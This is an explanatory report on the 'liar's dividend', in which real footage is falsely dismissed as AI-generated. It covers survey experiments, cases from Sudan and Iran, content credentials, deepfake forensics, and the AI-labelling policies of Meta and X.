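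### Experiments on denial

To test how people actually respond to false claims of misinformation, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response, while others saw a statement the researchers had written in which the politician falsely called the report misinformation. One version of the statement appealed to how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

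When the scandal was presented as text, appealing to uncertainty raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and 0.2 counts as a medium effect in political psychology. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who saw a denial. Support also rose among supporters of the other party.

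Video was much harder to deny. Schiff and colleagues tested both versions of the statement against video in two experiments, and only one of the four comparisons showed a significant gain. Blaming opponents produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen to 8%, from 22% in the first experiment. The result may reflect the election, the greater awareness or a different pool of participants, but the researchers could not tell which.

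Three of their other findings limit Alimardani's argument. Trust in the media did not fall when the politician called the story false rather than staying silent. Calling it misinformation did not help the politician significantly more than a plain denial, so the experiments don't show that talk of fakes adds anything. The effect on belief was unclear. In the last experiment, the share who thought the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, but earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question, found no significant change.

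The researchers also tested a fact-check placed straight after the denial. It removed the politician's gain, which was only 0.08 standard deviations in that experiment. Participants saw the correction within minutes, so the result doesn't show how well a correction works after two days.

### Experiments on warnings

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested whether warnings about deepfakes make people doubt real videos. In their first experiment, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try treating cancer with essential oils before conventional medicine. About 1,400 participants saw either the real recording or a deepfake version. Half also saw a warning above the video that computers could now make people appear to say things they never said.

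The warning made people more likely to call the video fake in both cases. On a seven-point scale, suspicion rose by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real recording. The two increases were not statistically different, and there was no sign that the warning helped people tell the videos apart.

The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose. The warning raised the share of participants who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also cut the share who correctly said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

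Ternovski and colleagues put an alarming message directly above the video and did not measure how long the effect lasted. Other kinds of teaching may do better. A researcher reports in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both helped people spot deepfakes of politicians. But people who spot more fakes may also reject more real videos, so a fair test has to count both.

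People mistake real images for AI-generated ones, and the reverse, even without being warned about fakes. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 users told the two apart with 54% accuracy, barely better than chance. Participants in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) mistook about one in five real images for AI-generated ones.

### Evidence from Sudan

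Both sets of political experiments took place in the United States. Mohamed (2026) studied Sudan in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*. The Sudanese army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war there since April 2023. Mohamed compared two false claims of AI that had very different results, but did not run an experiment.

In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that an embarrassing leaked recording of him was AI-generated, though it was authentic. Of 105 popular comments under his post, 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% expressed belief. Many commenters pointed to overlapping voices and inside jokes that they thought AI could not yet imitate, and others said his reputation was reason enough to doubt him.

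The other claim, made by supporters of the army early in the war, was that Hemedti, who leads the Rapid Support Forces, was dead and every video of him was fake. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour. Only 52.6% believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or weren't sure.

Mohamed attributes much of this to motivated reasoning, in which people accepted the claim of AI when they wanted it to be true. Many Sudanese wanted Hemedti dead, and few wanted to help Ardol. Popular comments are a poor sample of public opinion, and the two figures come from different kinds of research, so they aren't directly comparable. But the pattern fits Minab, where the first people to reject the photograph were opponents of the government that had posted it.

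### From political scandals to atrocities

The American experiments are good evidence that an easily made, false denial can help the person who makes it, even among people with no loyalty to that person. They are much weaker evidence about footage of killings. Participants mostly said whether they would support a retired politician, which is different from deciding whether soldiers shot into a crowd. An offensive remark is also much less serious than a massacre. People might refuse to excuse a massacre on so little evidence, or they might be more eager to believe that it never happened.

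The finding about video may not apply to Iran either. The clips in the experiments showed well-known people speaking to a camera. Protest footage from Iran is often blurred, shot from a distance and anonymous, and some of it shows only the ground. During a shutdown, much of the evidence comes out as written testimony and lists of the dead, and false denials worked best against text in the experiments. This suggests that Iranian evidence is more vulnerable than the American results for video imply, but neither American team tested this.

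Some researchers think that fears about misinformation are overstated. As Schiff and colleagues summarise the argument, fake news makes up a small part of what most people read and watch, reaches mainly committed partisans and competes with many other sources. Deepfakes don't appear to be unusually persuasive either. Barari, Lucas and Munger found that deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative American sample that invented scandals were real, but that false headlines and audio did just as well, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Governments denied massacres long before AI, and the denials of 2026 did not stop the UN's fact-finding mission from concluding that Iran had committed crimes against humanity. A sceptic can add that if warnings make people doubt real videos, campaigners who talk constantly about deepfakes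 may be causing some of that doubt.

The reply to sceptics is that persuasion is the wrong thing to measure, because a fake that fools hardly anyone can still leave people less willing to believe the next authentic video. The evidence on deepfakes is also less settled than the sceptics suggest. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake scandal videos substantially harmed politicians' reputations but text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks reduced the harm.

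The experiments on denials and warnings also date from 2020 to 2022, before most people could make a realistic video themselves. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thinks the 2026 war may have set a record for viral AI-generated content in a conflict. That makes it less reassuring that Americans used to see little fake news in peacetime, but it concerns only how much AI content spread. Neither Alimardani nor the sceptics have measured how many people stopped believing authentic footage because of that content.

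## What Alimardani proposes to protect real evidence

Whether or not false claims that footage is AI-generated persuade many people, witnesses in Iran still struggle to film abuses, send the footage out and prove that it is real. Alimardani and Rigot want to start with those witnesses. They propose treating wartime denial as a witnessing problem, which means trying to protect the people who record atrocities, and their evidence, before anyone can call it fake. They call it "an endless game of catch-up" to treat denial as a content problem, in which people spot and label individual fakes that are already circulating.

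Fact-checkers were right to label Yakoby's picture of blood-soaked streets as AI-generated, but the label did nothing to show that the real photographs from Shiraz were authentic. Labels on fakes would only help real footage if viewers could assume that every unlabelled picture was authentic, and nobody can check pictures fast enough to guarantee that.

Alimardani and Rigot therefore propose making witnessing safe and attaching signals of trust to what people record. They think neither is enough alone, and they still want platforms to label AI content as part of the second.

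### Filming and storing evidence safely

Apps such as ProofMode and Tella let witnesses record and encrypt evidence and control the identifying data attached to it. Encryption protects footage from a guard who searches a phone, although he can still demand the password or arrest someone for having the app. Investigators can use the time and location of a recording to help confirm it, but the police can use the same data to find whoever made it. A witness who controls this data can give it to an investigator and remove it from the public copy.

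Some capture apps also help users answer a later accusation of fakery. In the 2019 interview *A scientist's opinion*, Gregory explains "controlled capture", in which an app records when and where a picture was taken, computes a hash and signs the result. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's data, and any change to the file changes the code. If an investigator recomputes the hash years later and gets the same code, nobody has altered the file since the app signed it.

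The next danger is that footage never leaves the phone. Alimardani and Rigot recommend device-to-device messaging and name Briar and Delta Chat. Briar can pass messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi without an internet connection. Delta Chat ordinarily runs over email servers, so it is more useful when some of the network still works. Alimardani and Rigot also want archives to keep copies in many places, as the Syrian Archive of war crimes does, so that evidence survives if a server is attacked or a platform deletes it.

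WITNESS publishes guides in Farsi on preparing a phone for offline documentation and backing up images without a computer, and warns that "no image or testimony is worth a life". None of these measures would have helped the woman in Tehran who could not safely take out her phone.

### Satellite internet on ordinary phones

Alimardani told On the Media that Starlink was the only way documentation got out of Iran during the January blackout. Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service, which people use through a terminal with a small dish. Terminals cost over $1,000 and have to be smuggled into Iran, according to WITNESS's *Civil society coalition launches campaign calling for Direct-to-Cell satellite connectivity*. That mostly limits access to the privileged, but WITNESS says the worst atrocities happen in marginalised communities.

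Terminals are also dangerous to own. The security services can track them, and even before the 2026 war the government was trying to make satellite internet use punishable by prison, according to Freedom House's *Iran's internet blackout and authoritarian playbook*. People often share a terminal through a virtual private network (VPN), which runs over local infrastructure. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a human rights organisation, told ABC News that analysts can detect such sharing from traffic patterns. The authorities also jam the signal, and on 8 January users lost up to 30% of their data packets, according to TechRadar's *Iran's internet shutdown proves we need to go beyond Starlink and VPNs* (2026). SpaceX could also disable the terminals.

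Alimardani's preferred alternative is direct-to-cell service, which connects a phone to a satellite without a terminal. She says it can work with any smartphone made since 2020. The Washington Institute credits her with founding Direct2Cell, a coalition that campaigns for it. WITNESS, Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and the Center for Human Rights in Iran signed the coalition's call, *Direct-to-Cell Satellite Internet*. It asks companies to secure licences and radio spectrum for countries under authoritarian control, and to prepare for rapid activation in a crisis. It also asks governments to remove the legal barriers and help pay for access. Alimardani also wants concrete commitments from several satellite operators, so that people in a shutdown don't depend on one company's decision.

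The technology is only partly proven, although the coalition calls it proven. Early direct-to-cell services usually rely on cooperation with a local phone company. Alimardani told TechRadar that this would not work in Iran, where state-controlled providers would block it. A second generation of satellites could avoid the problem, but Freedom House notes that regulatory and business obstacles have kept direct-to-phone broadband from wide use. The coalition also points to Apple's emergency satellite service, which works on more than 200 million iPhones. That service handles short messages, which need far less capacity than a video of a shooting.

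Direct-to-cell would remove the smuggling and most of the cost for users, but companies would still decide whether to switch the service on over Iran. A government can also try to jam a phone's satellite signal, as it jams Starlink's.

### A photograph with credentials

The second task depends heavily on content credentials, which use the C2PA standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. WITNESS cites its leadership in that coalition in *Our Work on AI*, so Alimardani is recommending a standard that her employer helped to shape.

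Suppose Erfan Kouchari had photographed the strike on Niloofar Square with a camera that supports content credentials. When he pressed the shutter, the camera would have computed a hash of the image and written a short record of how and when it made the file. It would then have signed the record with a secret key stored in the camera. Anyone could check the signature with the matching public key.

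Next, Kouchari processes the picture heavily, as he did in reality. Editing software that supports the standard adds a second signed record, which lists the changes and links to the first. If he uses an AI tool to sharpen a face, the software can record that too. Software that doesn't support the standard may delete the credentials, or it may leave the old record attached to the altered picture, so the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

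Most of the loss happens on upload, when a platform typically makes its own compressed copy of a picture and can discard the attached data. A screenshot also loses the data, because it is a new image. The version that people argue about on X may have no record of its history, even if the photographer and the newspaper did everything correctly.

Alimardani and Rigot want device and software makers to build credentials in by default, and platforms to preserve them. An invisible watermark can help when a platform fails to preserve them, because it is part of the picture and can point to a stored copy of the credentials. In March, anlen and Alimardani suggested starting with photo agencies. That would have recorded Kouchari's edits before anyone accused him. But his accusers distrusted an agency affiliated with the Iranian state, and they might have distrusted its signature too.

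Credentials would have helped less with the Tank Man video. Any record from Masoud Payahu's phone would probably have disappeared when he posted the video to Instagram. At best, the AI tool later used on the screenshot could have recorded that it altered an existing picture. Viewers would then have known that the merged officers came from an AI edit and that the scene could still be real. Alimardani wants people to be able to make this distinction, particularly now that ordinary photo software includes AI retouching.

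### Credentials without names

Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, argue that provenance tools should record only what kind of content a piece of media is and how AI and human work combined to make it, without tying it to an individual's identity. A system that named the maker might catch some malicious users, but a repressive government could also use it to track dissidents and satirists.

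Leaving out the name gives only partial protection, because a precise time and location, or a code unique to one phone, can identify a person just as well. Payahu filmed from the building where he worked, so a location record would have led investigators to a short list of people. The camera angle alone could have done the same, which no rule about credentials can prevent.

The condition also makes verification harder, because the safest public copy leaves out the time and place. Capture apps partly solve this problem when they let a witness share the full record privately.

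Someone who removes credentials for safety may then seem to be hiding something. In a hypothetical set of 100 real clips and 100 fakes, suppose no fake has a valid credential. If only 5 of the real clips have one, 95 of the 195 unsigned clips are real, or about 49%, so a missing credential is almost no evidence that a clip is fake. If 90 of the real clips have one, only 10 of the 110 unsigned clips are real, or about 9%. As more real footage carries credentials, viewers have more reason to doubt unsigned footage, and much of the footage from Iran would be unsigned.

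If credentials were built in by default, without names, fewer people would need to remove them. This would not help people with old phones or anyone whose footage passes through an app that strips the data. When footage lacks credentials, as when it lacks a second camera angle, viewers should consider what people in Iran can safely do. Many viewers won't, and a government spokesperson would have good reason to discourage them from doing so.

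A valid signature can also lead people to trust a picture too much. It shows that a particular device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, which can answer an accusation that AI made it. Only verification can establish what happened in front of the camera, because the people in the picture may be acting. The video of cheering crowds at the aid site in Gaza could have carried valid credentials and still been propaganda. Someone can also use a signing camera to film a fake playing on a screen, which is why Gregory's description of controlled capture includes checks against re-filming an existing video.

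### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

Most footage has no credentials, so someone still has to examine disputed files. WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to give journalists and fact-checkers access to forensic experts they could not otherwise reach. Journalists submit suspicious recordings, and the experts analyse them with their own tools and judgement. WITNESS says the Force took cases from countries including India, Mexico, Ghana, Sudan, Ukraine, Venezuela and Georgia in its first two years.

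About a third of the cases submitted to the Force involve authentic media falsely called AI-generated, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026). In one case, a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana gave a campaign speech and then claimed the recording was doctored. The figure includes mistakes by audiences as well as denials by politicians, so it overstates the liar's dividend in the strict sense.

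The figure also doesn't measure what share of all accusations of AI are false. People send the Force files that somebody already disputes, and WITNESS's *Expression of interest* says the Force analyses "some of the most difficult deepfake cases". Files that are obviously fake or obviously real never reach it. The figure does show that the experts regularly deal with false accusations.

The experts often fail to reach an answer. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the cases the Force had analysed produced no reliable result, for reasons such as poor media quality and training data that did not represent the people or languages involved. Gregory described three audio cases at a conference session summarised in Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?*. The experts proved that two of the recordings were real, one of a politician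 calling a voter gullible and another that a politician had dismissed as AI. They could not determine whether the most serious one, a walkie-talkie recording of a military leader calling for the bombing of civilians, was real.

WITNESS responded with a framework called TRIED, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. Developers usually judge a detector by its accuracy on test files. TRIED's criteria also include whether the detector works on the compressed, blurry files that circulate in a crisis and in languages other than English, and whether people outside wealthy newsrooms can access it and understand its results. A score such as "73% likely AI" means little to a journalist who doesn't know how often the tool is wrong, or whether it can recognise the technique that made the file.

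### Evin prison and Borhan Street

Two videos from the June 2025 war show how much a finding depends on the other evidence investigators have. On 23 June Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Israel's foreign minister posted a clip on X of the prison gates blowing apart in what looked like a precise strike. The clip appeared within an hour of the attack, and Sky News and the BBC shared it. According to Alimardani and Gregory, it contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article, which AI tools could have animated. The Force's experts also judged the clip likely to be AI-generated. The real strike killed people near the prison and relatives visiting prisoners, but the clip showed only the gates.

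Eight days earlier, Iranian state media had released a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street, in the north of the city. It showed a bombed six-storey building, damaged cars and burst water pipes. Some of the Force's detection tools found evidence of generative AI, and its experts pointed to physical inconsistencies in the scene. BBC Verify, Hany Farid and other analysts found no conclusive signs of fakery, which doesn't prove the video was authentic. In July 2025 Alimardani and Gregory called the case unresolved.

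Investigators could compare the Evin clip with an older picture. For Borhan Street, they had a recording of a CCTV screen, with no metadata. Filming a screen adds distortions that can look like signs of AI, and it can also hide actual signs of AI. Content credentials from the phone that filmed the screen would not have settled the question, because they would have described that recording, not the CCTV footage.

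If the Borhan Street video is authentic, the Force's experts wrongly cast doubt on evidence of a strike that killed civilians. A mistake like that could strengthen the liar's dividend more than a fake heatmap would, because critics can't dismiss genuine experts as frauds. Gregory acknowledged the general danger when WITNESS launched TRIED, saying that faulty detection that experts can't easily explain to the public "makes it easy to deny the real".

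In this case the damage was limited because other evidence had confirmed the strike, the street and the casualties. A false finding would do more harm to evidence like the Shiraz photographs, which have little else to support them. Alimardani and Gregory reported the disagreement openly instead of defending their own experts' finding. That is probably the best safeguard available, although a denier can still quote only half of the result.

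### What Meta and X have done

Alimardani's proposals depend on platforms, which control the labels viewers see and the credentials that survive an upload. The Oversight Board reviews content decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. On 10 March 2026, the Board ruled that Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label to an AI-generated video that supposedly showed destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. A Facebook page posing as a news source had posted the video in June 2025, and it received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta did not review it, according to the Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*.

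The Board can overturn a decision about a single post, but its wider recommendations do not bind Meta. It made seven such recommendations, and Meta responded on 8 May. Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, describes the responses in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
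| Review dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for outside partners | Already part of its work, according to Meta |
| Attach provenance data and invisible watermarks to the output of Meta's own AI tools | Partly implemented |
| Show content credentials at scale wherever they exist | Partly implemented |
| Invest in better detection tools | Partly implemented |
| Apply "High Risk" labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
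| Explain the penalties for failing to disclose AI content | Assessing feasibility |

Mansour writes that Meta has fully or partly implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021, but a few have been under assessment for more than two years. The Board was concerned by reports that Meta applies the C2PA standard inconsistently, even to content from its own AI tools. Most of the seven recommendations deal with finding and labelling fakes. The recommendation to display credentials could do the most for a real video from Iran, provided the video still has them when it reaches Meta.

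X announced its own rule on 3 March, in the first week of the war. Creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they are AI-generated lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and repeat offenders lose it permanently. 404 Media notes in *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) that they can keep posting the videos. The rule doesn't affect the many users who earn nothing from X.

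There is little evidence that X enforced the rule consistently. According to Chopra, Dubey and Pestre in *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, X did not answer when AFP asked how many accounts it had stopped paying. One paying subscriber ignored a request from X's head of product to label an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames, and the video passed two million views. In April Alimardani noted that X had published no enforcement data. The same month, ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) described two coordinated networks that had posted AI-generated war footage. One video with more than 11 million views had a label, but others with millions of views did not. X later removed many of the accounts, but ISD could not tell whether X had recognised them as parts of a network.

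In November X presented a more ambitious plan. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X is developing labels that will explain how somebody used AI in a post as well as whether they did. These labels could distinguish a photograph sharpened with AI from one generated by it. X will rely more on automated tagging because it is faster, and it expects creators to challenge labels they think are wrong. But an automated system can put an AI label on authentic footage, and someone in Iran who has lost their internet connection can't challenge it.
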